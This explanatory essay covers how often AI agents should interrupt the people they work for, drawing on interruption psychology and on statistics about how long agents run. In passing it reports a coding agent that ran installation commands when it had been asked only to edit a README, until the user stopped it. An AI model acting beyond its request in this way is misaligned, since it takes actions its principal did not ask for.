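# The cost of interrupting people, and how often AI agents should check in

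## What a check-in is and what it costs

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It opens files, runs programs, and searches the web, choosing each step based on the result of the last, mostly with nobody watching. The person it works for is its principal. A check-in is any occasion when the agent needs the principal's attention, either to settle a doubt or to get approval for an action. Check-ins take up the principal's time and break their concentration, but an agent that never checks in can work for hours in a direction nobody wanted. How often agents should check in depends on how serious these two problems are.

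A researcher has survey data from eight countries, each collected by a different team. She asks an agent to clean the files and merge them into one table. The job will take about six hours, which she spends writing the paper that will use the data. In the first hour, the agent finds a suspicious number of zeros in the income column of one country's file. They may stand for people with no income, or the team there may have typed 0 whenever someone refused to answer. The agent can't tell which from the file alone. It can guess and carry on, or it can stop and ask the researcher, who knows the answer but is in the middle of writing a paragraph.

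### Four kinds of check-in

Check-ins differ mainly in what they require of the person.

| Kind | What the principal has to do | In the data-cleaning job |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Supply a fact or a preference that the agent lacks | Do the zeros mean no income, or no answer? |
| Permission prompt | Allow or refuse one specific action before it runs | May the agent delete 4,000 duplicate rows from the shared database? |
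| Plan review | Judge a series of steps before the agent starts on them | The order of merging, the rule for outliers, the columns to drop |
| Progress report | Read it and decide whether to step in | Three of eight files are done, with 2% of rows discarded |

A clarifying question usually has a short answer that the principal already knows. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents working for one person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The person can answer either question in a few words.

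A permission prompt is quicker still to answer, since it takes only a click. Judging whether the action is safe takes more effort, but the principal can click without doing so. A plan review takes the most reading, but it can reveal several misunderstandings before any of them does damage. A progress report is the only one of the four that the principal can ignore without holding anything up.

In practice, the types of check-in overlap. In one session from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the agent stopped to confirm which workflow the user preferred and laid out a set of options. This was phrased as a clarifying question but included much of what a plan review would cover.

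Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had stopped in 500,000 completed turns. The agent was offering the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, gathering test results or diagnostic information in 21%, clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13%, asking for missing passwords or access in 12%, and seeking approval before an action in 11%. Questions about what the user wanted were therefore much more common than requests for approval. But the count probably leaves out most permission prompts, because it covers only why turns ended, and Claude Code by default also requires the user to approve each action by hand.

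The kinds of check-in also differ in timing. A plan review comes at the start, and a progress report can come at an expected milestone. Clarifying questions are harder to schedule around because they come up whenever the agent runs into something odd. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand long projects to other people and to AI systems, proposes that the agent and user go through the likely milestones and ambiguities before the work begins and agree which deserve a check-in. Participants wanted a good deal of control but did not want to spend the whole project managing.

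### The stages of an interruption

An interruption can be divided into four stages. The first is the alert, a sound or a badge on the screen, after which the researcher knows that something is waiting for her, whether or not she looks at it. The second is the switch, when she stops writing, opens the agent's window and lets go of the argument she was holding in her head. In the third, she reads the question and answers it, perhaps after looking up how that country's team coded refusals. The fourth is the return, when she rereads her half-finished paragraph, works out what she meant to say next, and types the next sentence. The time between sending the answer and typing that sentence is the resumption lag.

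An agent's log records when the question went out and when the answer arrived, but not when the person got back to their previous task. Estimates of the cost of check-ins based on response times therefore leave out the time spent getting back to work.

Wang and colleagues take a similar approach in a mathematical model of several agents that share one person. The model has one cost for sending a question, another for the person's time answering it, and a third for each period a task remains unfinished. The agent incurs the first cost even if it finds the answer itself and withdraws the question before anyone has read it. This matches the alert stage, since a notification has already drawn some attention by the time the agent withdraws it. The model has no separate cost for getting back to work, so one of the other costs has to include it.

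The penalty for unfinished tasks covers delay to the work, which is separate from any mental effect on the researcher. If she is at lunch when the question about the zeros arrives, an agent that stops and waits loses the whole lunch hour. An agent that moves on to the seven files without suspicious zeros may lose no time, and Wang and colleagues include this possibility in their model. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents cope with incomplete instructions, also lists this delay as a drawback of asking, along with the interruption itself and the loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much. The study assumes the effect on confidence and does not measure it.

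### Too many questions and too few

Frequent check-ins do two kinds of harm. They take the researcher's attention away from her paper, so she writes less, and perhaps worse. They also make her answers less careful. By the fifteenth permission prompt of the afternoon, she may click "allow" without reading it, which harms her data. This pattern is known as approval fatigue.

One of these harms can increase without the other. A prompt that she approves in one second without reading takes very little of her attention but gives her no protection. A designer who measured only the time check-ins take would rate this prompt the best in the system.

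Asking too little does a different kind of damage. Suppose the agent guesses that the zeros are real incomes. It uses them to estimate missing values elsewhere, discards some high earners in that country as outliers, and merges the result with the other seven files. Five hours later the researcher, who has not been watching, notices that one country looks implausibly poor. She has to find the original mistake, work out which later steps depended on it, and explain to the agent what to redo. The outcome was milder in a coding session in *SWE-chat*, where the user was watching. The user asked for a change to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request.

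Pu and colleagues at Scale AI tested how much missing information lowers agents' success rates and how much asking questions helps. They started with tasks that agents could complete, or at least get well into, when the instructions were complete. They then deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions and ran the agents again, with and without a tool for asking a user questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had originally succeeded on every task from one benchmark, MCP-Atlas, where success means that at least one of three attempts worked. Its success rate fell to 44.7% with one piece of information missing and 40.3% with two, and being able to ask raised those rates by 23.7 and 37.1 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100% to 60.5% and 38.7%, and gained 13.2 and 41.9 points from asking.

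We can't infer much about everyday work from the size of the fall, because Pu and colleagues kept only those MCP-Atlas tasks that their reference models could solve, and agents had failed every trial on half of the altered versions they selected. The recovery is more informative, although the user was played by a language model that held the deleted information, was always available and never grew tired of questions. Even with this ideal user, neither model got back to 100%.

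In the study, vague wording could be worse than leaving a detail out. When the instructions referred to "the file" without specifying which one, agents often confidently assumed the wrong one, but when the detail was missing entirely, they sometimes noticed the gap. If the researcher had written "treat income the usual way", she might well have been worse off than if she had not mentioned income.

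An agent therefore has to tell the doubts that matter from the ones it can settle alone. *Calm Agent* (2026), a paper on interfaces that demand attention only occasionally, treats this as an unsolved problem. An agent that asks about every ambiguity leaves the user to do the interpreting, but one that acts on unsupported assumptions may produce results the user did not want.

### How long agents run unattended

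The longer an agent runs, the more work a wrong guess can spoil if nobody notices it. Published figures on running time are easy to misread because some measure elapsed time and others measure how long a person would have needed for the same task.

Anthropic's February 2026 study measures the length of a turn, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks something, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data on Claude Code from a software-analytics firm's customers up to late April 2026, gives a median of one minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The difference between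 45 and 94 minutes doesn't show growth over time, because the two companies observed different users and the Jellyfish figure includes idle gaps. Some of the longest runs were mostly spent waiting, for instance for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

Later in 2026, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reported how many hours a day people had Codex, OpenAI's agent, working for them. On 11 June 2026 the median for OpenAI employees was 2.5 hours, and employees at the 99th percentile had recently reached about 71 hours a day. The measure adds up the hours of agents running side by side, so it doesn't show how long a single unattended stretch lasted.

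Other numbers describe the size of the task. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimated the task length for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the model as able to "work for" that long. METR's measure is the time a person would need for the task, as Anthropic's February study explains for an earlier model, and the agent may finish much sooner or later. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* has the newest such figures, which run to October 2026. By OpenAI's own estimate, its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports OpenAI's finding that, over the six months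 to September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

Some developers already run agents for far longer than six hours. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes experiments at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, in which hundreds of coding agents worked at once on a single project for weeks. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (November 2026), a guide for developers, covers agents that run indefinitely over many sessions. Neither shows how common such runs are. Going by the clock measurements from early 2026, the researcher's six-hour job would have been rare in ordinary coding work.

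### The numbers in the example

The figures below, used to compare the cost of asking with the cost of guessing, are assumptions. Suppose the researcher sends her answer 1.5 minutes after the alert and needs another 4.5 minutes to get back into her paper. The full cost of one check-in, c, is then 6 minutes of her time. Suppose also that if the agent acts on a wrong guess, she spends 60 minutes finding the error, explaining it and checking the repaired data. The cost of a wrong guess, W, is then 60 minutes.

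On these numbers, ten check-ins take as much of her time as one wrong guess. If the agent checked in every half hour for six hours, including once at the end, she would lose 72 minutes, a fifth of her writing time. Three quarters of each interruption comes after she has sent her answer, so a better-designed prompt that halved the time before that would only reduce c from 6 minutes to 5.25.

Both figures are rough simplifications. A plan review would take longer than 1.5 minutes to answer, and a permission prompt may take a few seconds. W would be lower if she caught the mistake at once. W counts only her time, not the hours the agent spends repeating the work, and it assumes that she finds the mistake. If the zeros went into the published paper as real incomes, the harm would be far greater than an hour of lost time.

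## How interruptions disrupt a task and how long recovery takes

Most of c depends on the assumed 4.5 minutes that the researcher needs to get back into her paper. When psychologists time how long people take to resume a task in the laboratory, they usually measure a few seconds. A popular claim, based on observations in offices, is that it takes 23 minutes. The two numbers measure different things, and neither directly measures the time the researcher loses.

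### Why people lose their place

In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) argue that goals are ordinary memories, which people forget as they forget anything else. By a goal they mean a mental representation of something a person intends to do, which can be as small as "end this paragraph with the sample size". Many psychologists had assumed that the mind keeps goals in a stack, so that finishing the top one exposes the one beneath. If that were so, a researcher who stopped mid-sentence to answer an agent's question would still know what she had meant to write when she finished answering. Several later experiments set out to test Altmann and Trafton's explanation.

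In their theory, every goal has a level of activation, and the most active goal at any moment comes to mind and guides what a person does. While the researcher writes, she keeps calling up the sentence she is working towards, which keeps it active. When she turns to the agent's question, she stops calling it up, and its activation begins to fall. She also has to concentrate for a second or two to make a new goal, answering the question, more active than the old one. After she answers, the new goal gradually fades too, but because it is more recent, it tends to stay more active than the goal of writing the sentence.

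The formula for activation is short:

m = ln(n / √T)

Here m is the goal's activation, n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the time since she formed it. Activation rises each time she recalls the goal and falls as time passes.

Suppose the researcher spends two seconds fixing her next sentence in mind. Altmann and Trafton assume that each retrieval takes a tenth of a second, so she retrieves the sentence 20 times. With T in seconds, its activation is ln(20/√2), or 2.65. She then spends 30 seconds on the agent's question without thinking about the sentence. By then n is still 20 but T is 32, so the sentence's activation has dropped to 1.26. If she retrieved the goal of answering the question 30 times in those 30 seconds, its activation is 1.70, which is higher than the sentence's even though she has finished with the question. Because activation also fluctuates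 at random, she may still remember the sentence unaided, but the chance is less than even.

The formula also implies that forgetting slows down. Activation falls by the same amount, about 0.69, each time T quadruples, so the sentence loses as much between the second and the eighth second as it does between the eighth and the thirty-second. Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) say in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* that the formula matches behaviour reasonably well up to a few tens of seconds, but that a fuller equation may do better beyond that.

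The researcher recalls the sentence with the help of a cue, something she sees or thinks of that she associates with it. The cue adds activation to the old goal, and in the example any addition above 0.44 would make that goal the most active again. But the cue works only if she attended to it and the goal together before she left, because that is how the association forms. It works better if it is hard to overlook and reminds her of few other things. A half-typed sentence on the screen is a good cue if she was looking at it, with the next words in mind, when the alert came. If she was checking a table in another window, she may return to the half-typed sentence and not remember how she meant to finish it.

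Altmann and Trafton tested the theory by simulating the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and must often set aside the goal of moving a large disk while they clear the smaller ones. Their simulation reproduced the times and errors in an existing dataset. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) extended the theory to remembering to do something later. A match with data from one puzzle is modest support for the theory, and experiments that interrupt people test it better.

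### What a warning is worth

If the theory is right, people who get a moment to prepare before an interruption should return to their task faster. Trafton and colleagues tested this with 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who planned attacks in a computer game that involved allocating tanks, fuel and munitions. The screen switched 30 times over three sessions to a different job, classifying aircraft and missile sites on a radar-like display for about 30 seconds. A flashing window warned eight people 8 seconds before each switch, and in that time they could think but not act. The other nine got no warning. The software also moved the mouse pointer and deactivated every window, so that nobody could use them to mark their place.

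The participants talked aloud, which let the researchers count how often they prepared for their return to the task. Those with a warning averaged 13.5 times over the 30 interruptions. Those without one averaged 3.1, and did so while already busy with the aircraft. Most often, participants decided what they would do when they returned. One participant, with an overloaded tank, planned to adjust the munitions "when I come back". Others repeated to themselves where they had stopped.

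In the first session, people who were warned of an interruption made their next move about 4 seconds sooner afterwards than people who were not. By the second session the difference was no longer statistically significant, because the people without a warning had got better at returning to the task. In the third session, people still took slightly over a second longer to make their first move after an interruption than they took between ordinary moves.

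The warning took 8 seconds and saved only 4. Trafton and colleagues suggest that 1 or 2 seconds would have worked as well, which their theory implies but this experiment did not test. The groups had only eight and nine people, so the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit in the later sessions. The improvement with practice matters more for agents, because someone who is interrupted in the same way many times a day may learn to recover faster, at least when recovering means making the next move in a game.

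### Interruptions of a few seconds

A permission prompt may take only three seconds to answer. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, tested whether interruptions that short disrupt a task. They taught 300 students a repeating sequence of seven small judgements, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. At U, for example, students decided whether a character was underlined or italic, and at N whether a letter was near the start of the alphabet or far from it. Every display allowed all seven judgements, so students had to remember which came next. About every six steps, they had to type a few characters into a box before continuing.

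Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average. On the next step, students picked the wrong place in the sequence 5.8% of the time, against 1.8% on later steps. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds, and the corresponding error rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. The effect was gone by the second step after an interruption. The students were no worse at the judgements themselves, such as telling red from yellow. When they picked the right step, they were about 0.3 seconds slower than usual after a four-character interruption and not measurably slower after a two-character one.

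The 2.8-second interruption lasted about as long as one ordinary step, and spending that time on the task did no such harm. Memory fading over time therefore can't be the whole explanation for the errors. Altmann and colleagues attribute them to the shift of attention, which cuts off the activation that normally spreads from one step to the next. On their account, shortening an interruption does not eliminate the harm.

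Altmann and colleagues compare their task to applying a familiar statistical procedure to new data. If the researcher were doing that, a prompt from an agent could lead her to skip or repeat a step, even if she cleared it in three seconds. Writing is probably safer, since the page shows her how far she has got. Altmann and colleagues note that most earlier experiments had found the opposite pattern, in which people were slower to resume but made no extra errors. Many of those experiments gave people a richer display, and they could take the time to work out from it where they had been.

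### Longer and harder interruptions

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) measured how the length of an interruption affects the time people need to resume a task. Students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the screen switched to a different task, following a moving aeroplane with the mouse. In the first experiment, with 12 students, the interruptions lasted 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The students took 1.55 seconds on average to make their next click after an interruption, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks when uninterrupted.

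The second experiment extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. Return times followed a logarithmic curve closely:

resumption lag in milliseconds = 1,032 + 189 × ln(length of interruption in seconds)

On this curve the students took 1.24 seconds to return from a 3-second interruption and 1.80 seconds to return from a 58-second one, so an interruption 19 times as long made the return only 45% slower. The curve began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds, roughly as we would expect if forgetting is fast at first and then slows. This also helps explain why Gillie and Broadbent found in 1989 that neither 30-second nor 2.75-minute interruptions did measurable harm, and concluded that length alone was not critical. Monk and colleagues point out that both durations lie on the flat part of the curve, and that the 1989 measures were too coarse to detect a delay of a second.

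In their third experiment, Monk and colleagues varied how much thought the interruption required. Thirty-six students got either a blank screen, the aeroplane task, or a stream of spoken letters, each of which they had to compare with the letter before. Students took 1.32 seconds to return to the main task after the blank screen, 1.61 after the aeroplane task and 1.79 after the letters. With the letters, return times also rose more steeply as the interruption grew longer, and students made more errors when they returned. Monk and colleagues reason that people mentally rehearse what they were doing if the interruption leaves them room to, and that the letters prevented this. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) had already found, with a different puzzle, that people took longer to return after longer or more complex interruptions.

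A question the researcher can answer from memory, then, probably disrupts her thinking less than one that sends her to look up how that country's team coded refusals. The experiments don't show how much less, because they measured the time to the next click on a simple machine, and a person can click or type a few words long before she has reconstructed the argument she was working on.

### Faster work, at a price

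People who are slow to resume a task after an interruption do not always take longer to finish it. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a personnel manager back from holiday with a full inbox. Each person answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" interrupted every two minutes by telephone or instant message. The questions concerned either personnel matters, such as how many employees were in that day, or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

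Excluding the time spent on the interruptions, people took 22.8 minutes to finish the emails when nobody interrupted them, 20.3 minutes when interrupted with related questions and 20.6 with unrelated ones. When interrupted, they made no more mistakes and were no less polite, but their emails were slightly shorter. They rated their stress at 9.5 and 9.1 on a 20-point scale in the two interrupted conditions, against 6.9 without interruptions, and reported more frustration, effort and time pressure. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect to lose time work faster to make up for it. They acknowledge that people may still have been slow to return to an email, with faster typing afterwards hiding the delay.

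The result is a reason to be wary of judging check-ins by output alone, since the researcher could finish her pages on schedule and still be strained by the interruptions. It also suggests that an agent's question is no less disruptive when it concerns the same project, because related questions took up as much of people's time as unrelated ones.

But the task made interruptions easier to handle. Each email took about two minutes, so people rarely had much to keep in mind, and the whole set took only about 20 minutes. Mark and colleagues say they can't tell whether people would cope over a longer period or whether the stress would build up. In contrast to Mark and colleagues, Conard and Marsh found in *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time*, a study of 110 undergraduates, that interruptions lengthened the task and left stress unchanged.

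Findings on the quality of work also conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *Even Small Distractions Derail Productivity* describes research at George Mason University in which interruptions made people's work worse as well as slower. But in the experiments reported in *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, an interruption did not make people's final choices worse overall. There is stronger evidence that people are often slower, or more likely to lose their place, just after an interruption, whatever its effect on the whole task.

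### Where the 23 minutes come from

The inbox experiment, *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, did not find that people need 23 minutes to refocus after an interruption, although that claim is widespread. Teknion, an office furniture company, attributes a version of it to the paper in the article *Focus Interrupted*, which says that emails, social media and chats each throw a person off track for an average of 23 minutes. The nearest number in the paper is 22.8 minutes, which is how long the emails took people who were not interrupted.

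The figure comes from Gloria Mark's field studies, and she gives it in the slides for a 2008 talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking*. Observers followed 36 office workers for about three days each and timed everything they did to the second. They grouped these activities into "working spheres", Mark's term for what are roughly projects, each with its own aim, people and materials. When workers broke off a piece of work and resumed it on the same day, they took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to it.

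The observers timed how long people stayed away from an interrupted task, which averaged about 23 minutes. During that time, people worked in an average of 1.92 other spheres. Mark also reports that people typically spent about 10.5 minutes in one sphere before switching or being interrupted, so two other spheres would take up around 20 of the 23 minutes. This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages that describe different sets of events, but people seem to have spent most of the 23 minutes on other work rather than regaining concentration.

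Even as a measure of time away from a task, the figure leaves out the 18% of interrupted work that people did not resume that day, and Mark also excluded the last hour of the working day. The workers started 44% of the interruptions themselves. They said that getting back into a task was a large burden, but the slides don't give a separate time for it.

The 23 minutes are still relevant to check-ins, because a person who leaves a task to answer a question often does not go straight back. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, call this a chain of diversion, in which an alert draws someone into their email and they then drift to other programs before returning to the original work. They logged 2,267 hours of computer activity over two weeks by 27 people at Microsoft, including developers, researchers and managers. On average, 4.3 email alerts and 3.2 instant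 messages arrived each hour.

Iqbal and Horvitz counted a switch as a response to an alert if it came within 15 seconds. People who responded that quickly left their work about 2.4 seconds after an email alert and 1.7 seconds after a message alert. By Trafton and colleagues' estimate, that is barely enough time to memorize what to do next. To exclude brief glances, Iqbal and Horvitz counted a task as resumed only once the person had spent more than 15 seconds in the program they had left. This test is stricter than the one in laboratory studies, which count the first click, but it still doesn't measure whether the person has remembered what they were doing.

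The cost of a check-in, c, should include only the time the researcher spends rebuilding her argument. If she answers the question about the zeros and then deals with her email for 15 minutes, she has postponed her paper but hasn't lost those 15 minutes, because she had to deal with the email anyway. Setting c to 23 minutes would also count time she spent on other useful work.

### The fixed part of a check-in

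Much of the disruption from a check-in does not depend on the length of the question. Noticing the alert, switching to the question and returning to the task all take time, whether the agent needs one word from the researcher or a page. Experiments partly support this: interruptions of under 3 seconds doubled the rate of sequence errors, and people took only about 50% longer to return to a task after a one-minute interruption than after a 3-second one. The disruption therefore has a fixed part and a part that grows with the question, and a researcher who gets ten short questions one at a time goes through the fixed part ten times.

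Suppose the 1.5 minutes before the researcher sends her answer consist of half a minute to notice the alert and open the window, and one minute to read and answer a one-line question. A message with ten such questions would then take ten minutes to read and answer. The totals depend heavily on how long she needs to get back into her paper.

| Time to get back into the paper | Ten one-line questions, sent separately | One message with all ten questions |
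|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, as in the laboratory | 16 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 35 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 4.5 minutes, as assumed for the researcher | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |

If recovery takes the assumed 4.5 minutes, asking questions separately takes four times as much time as asking them together. With laboratory return times, it takes only 50% more. Grouping questions saves time in every row, but how much depends on how long a person needs to recover a complicated train of thought in the middle of a working day, which the experiments did not measure. The participants had learned a small task an hour or a day earlier, and usually left it for under a minute. Picking up a half-written argument takes longer than remembering the next step in programming a video recorder, so 5 seconds is surely too low for the researcher.

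People returned to the task faster with practice in the tank game, and Monk and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people resumed faster when interruptions came more often. Ten questions in an afternoon might therefore take somewhat less than ten times as much of her time as one question. But spending ten minutes on the agent's questions probably makes it harder to return to the paper than spending one minute does. Even if this doubled her return time to 9 minutes, the single message would take 19.5 minutes, still about a third of the hour.

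Some questions can't wait to be grouped with nine others. The researcher should lose less time to an alert that reaches her at the end of a paragraph than to one in the middle. But shortening a question doesn't reduce the fixed time lost to each interruption. If the agent asked five separate questions instead of ten, she would save 30 of the 60 minutes, far more than if it asked all ten at half the length.

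## When in a person's work an interruption does least harm

How long the researcher needs to get back into her paper depends partly on what she was doing when the alert came. The question about the zeros takes a minute to read and answer whenever it arrives. If she is just finishing a paragraph, she has little to remember while she answers, but if she is halfway through a sentence comparing two estimates, she has to rebuild the comparison afterwards.

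### Breakpoints

A breakpoint is a moment between two parts of a person's task. The idea comes from psychologists who showed people films of others folding clothes or washing dishes and asked them to mark where one action ended and the next began. The viewers largely agreed on the boundaries, though they had not done the tasks.

*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) applies the idea to computer work and distinguishes three sizes of breakpoint. A programmer reaches a fine breakpoint when she stops editing code and compiles it, a medium one when she moves to another file in the same project, and a coarse one when she leaves the project to put on some music. For the researcher, the rough equivalents are the end of a sentence, the end of a section and the end of a writing session. Iqbal and Bailey report that in their earlier experiments, interruptions were less disruptive at larger breakpoints. But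 larger breakpoints are rarer, so waiting for one delays a question longer.

One explanation, which Miyata and Norman proposed in 1986, is that mental workload dips between the steps of a task. Altmann and Trafton's theory of memory for goals leads to a similar prediction. Once the researcher has finished a paragraph, she no longer needs to keep its goal in mind, so it does no harm if the goal fades while she answers the agent.

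### Testing good and bad moments

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether people mind an interruption less at a breakpoint. They first asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and mark the breakpoints. Then 16 students each did 12 short tasks, in which they corrected a document, summarized a news clip or found a publication on the web. During nine of the tasks, a window filled the screen with the opening of a news story, and the student had to pick a headline for it. An experimenter watching the student's screen sent the window either at random or at a moment predicted from the recordings to be good or bad. In the document task, a good moment came just after a correction and a bad one came during typing.

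Students rated their annoyance 56% higher when interrupted at bad moments than at good ones, their frustration 49% higher and their time pressure 55% higher. But the timing made no measurable difference to how long the tasks took or how quickly students resumed them. The software logged events only to the nearest second, so it could have missed small delays.

An agent that ignores timing interrupts at random moments, so for check-ins the comparison with random moments matters more than the comparison with bad ones. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at good ones, and frustration 20% higher, but the study had just 16 students, and only the difference in time pressure was statistically reliable. The news-clip task also exaggerates the harm of bad moments, because the window covered the clip while it was still playing, which would annoy anyone whether or not it came at a breakpoint.

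In earlier work, Iqbal and Bailey tracked people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, to find the workload at each boundary between steps in a task. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (2005), they interrupted 12 people as they planned routes, edited documents or sorted email. The interruptions came at the boundaries with the lowest and highest workload and at random moments.

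| Moment of interruption | Seconds to resume the task | Annoyance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-workload boundary | 2.06 | 1.69 |
| Random moment | 5.66 | 2.35 |
| Highest-workload boundary | 6.69 | 2.07 |

People resumed the task almost three times faster when interrupted at a low-workload boundary than at a random moment. The differences in annoyance narrowly missed statistical significance, and interruptions at random moments annoyed people slightly more than those at the moments expected to be worst.

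In this experiment, even the worst moments to interrupt fell between steps. When people edited a document, the best moment was after the last correction and before saving, and the worst was after they had placed the cursor and before they typed the new words. Placing the cursor completes a step, but the person still has the next words in mind. So an agent that waited for any pause in the researcher's typing would often interrupt her just as she had worked out what to write.

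The saving over a random moment was less than 4 seconds, about what the tank-game players gained from a warning. Iqbal and Bailey report larger effects in their summary of Bailey and Konstan (2006), which compared interruptions between tasks with interruptions during them. In the largest effects, people interrupted by a notification in the middle of a task took 27% longer to finish it and made twice as many errors.

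No one in these experiments was in the middle of working out an argument. If the researcher's 4.5 minutes of recovery shrank in the same proportion as the lag in Iqbal and Bailey's experiment, she would recover in about 1.6 minutes, and c would fall from 6 minutes to about 3. The calculations below use 3 minutes for a check-in at a breakpoint, but that figure is a guess.

### Four ways to deliver a question

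Choosing a good moment is only one way to reduce the harm of an interruption. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) illustrates its methods with the example of a person who steers an unmanned aircraft while eight software agents look for news that could affect its mission.

- Immediate: an agent interrupts as soon as it has something, and the operator has to stop and deal with it.
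- Negotiated: the agent announces that it has something, and the operator decides when to look, or whether to.
- Mediated: a go-between, such as a digital assistant, decides when the agents may interrupt.
- Scheduled: the agents may interrupt only at set times, such as every 15 minutes.

McFarlane compared the methods in a game. Thirty-six people moved stretcher-bearers to catch characters jumping from a building, while 80 small matching puzzles interrupted each four-and-a-half-minute round. In the negotiated version, a brief flash announced a puzzle and the player chose when to open it. In the mediated version, the software held puzzles back until few characters were in the air. In the scheduled version, it showed the waiting puzzles every 25 seconds.

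| Goal | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the game | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Few switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Accuracy on the puzzles | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Finishing all the puzzles | Immediate or mediated | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Answering puzzles promptly | Immediate | Negotiated or scheduled |
| Players' preference | Negotiated or mediated | Immediate or scheduled |

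No method was best on every measure. McFarlane recommends negotiation in general, and immediate interruption where even small delays matter. Seventeen players liked negotiation most, but nine ranked it third or last.

An AI agent could use the negotiated method by showing a badge that the researcher opens when she likes. She would keep control over her writing, but the agent might wait all afternoon for an answer, much as the players left more puzzles unsolved. McFarlane also cites earlier work in which people sometimes preferred an immediate interruption because deciding when to deal with it took effort. People may well prefer the same for a permission prompt that takes three seconds to answer.

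The scheduled method probably suits the researcher better than it suited the players, because her paper stays as she left it, while the game's characters kept falling behind the puzzles that covered them. She can also choose the times, or agree on milestones with the agent in advance, as *Compass vs Railway Tracks* proposes.

### Bounded deferral

A mediated system needs a rule for how long to hold a message. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a simple one, which they call bounded deferral. It gives each message a longest acceptable delay and works as follows:

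1. If the person is free when the message arrives, deliver it at once.
2. If she is busy, hold the message and start a clock.
3. If she becomes free before the clock reaches the limit, deliver the message then.
4. If she is still busy at the limit, deliver it anyway.

Suppose the question about the zeros arrives at 10:00 and can wait 20 minutes. If the researcher finishes her paragraph at 10:07, the question appears then. If she is still in the middle of it at 10:20, the question appears anyway, and the agent has waited 20 minutes without making the interruption any less disruptive.

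How often that happens depends on how quickly she reaches a breakpoint. Assume she is busy when the question arrives and finishes a paragraph every ten minutes on average, with the same chance of finishing in any minute, however long she has been writing it. The chance that she reaches a breakpoint within D minutes is then 1 − e^(−D/10), and the average wait is ten minutes times that chance.

| Longest delay allowed | Chance of a breakpoint in time | Average wait | Average cost to her |
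|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 3.9 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 86% | 8.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 98% | 9.8 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

With a limit of 20 minutes, the question takes 2.6 fewer minutes of her time on average, and the agent waits 8.6 minutes. In every row, each minute of waiting saves her 0.3 minutes. If every minute of delay did the same harm, the limit would serve no purpose, and the system should either deliver every question at once or wait for a breakpoint however long it took. A limit makes sense when each further minute of delay does more harm than the last, for instance because the question loses value as the agent works on. It also makes sense if a long wait is a sign that she is in an unusually long stretch of writing. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information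 Awareness with Interruption*, treat the choice of limit as a general problem in decision theory.

Horvitz and colleagues found that busy spells were usually much shorter than ten minutes. Their software monitored 113 people at Microsoft over three working days. Each person had set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on their computer activity and nearby conversation. The software recorded 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 52 seconds.

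The average wait for a message is longer than those figures suggest. In a smaller study of two people, Horvitz and colleagues took the average wait to be half the average busy spell. That is correct only if all spells are equally long, because a message is more likely to arrive during a long spell than a short one. For a message that arrives at a random moment in a busy spell, the average wait is:

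average wait = (mean² + standard deviation²) / (2 × mean)

For the 113 people this gives 53 seconds, which is longer than the average spell itself but still under a minute. A more serious concern is that someone thinking through an argument with her hands off the keyboard could easily have counted as free, depending on the rules she had set.

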